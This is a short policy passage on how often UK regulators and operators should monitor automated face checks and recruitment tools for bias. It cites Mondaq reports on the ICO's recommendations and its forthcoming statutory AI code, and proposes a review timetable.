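Monitoring should be frequent enough to catch faults but not so frequent that chance dominates the results. Mondaq's *UK data regulator calls for review of automated recruitment* reports that the ICO's recommendations for recruitment include monthly bias reviews. For face checks, monthly figures on waiting times and lockouts make sense, but comparisons between groups may need a year of pooled data.

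The regulator should publish a first set of results after 12 months and review the whole rule after 24, on a date written into it. In Britain, the ICO's statutory code on AI and automated decisions could set this timetable. Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* reports that the code is not expected to take effect until 2027, and that courts will have to take it into account. If a review is late, the requirement should stay in force, so that neither the regulator nor the operators can weaken it by failing to collect the evidence.
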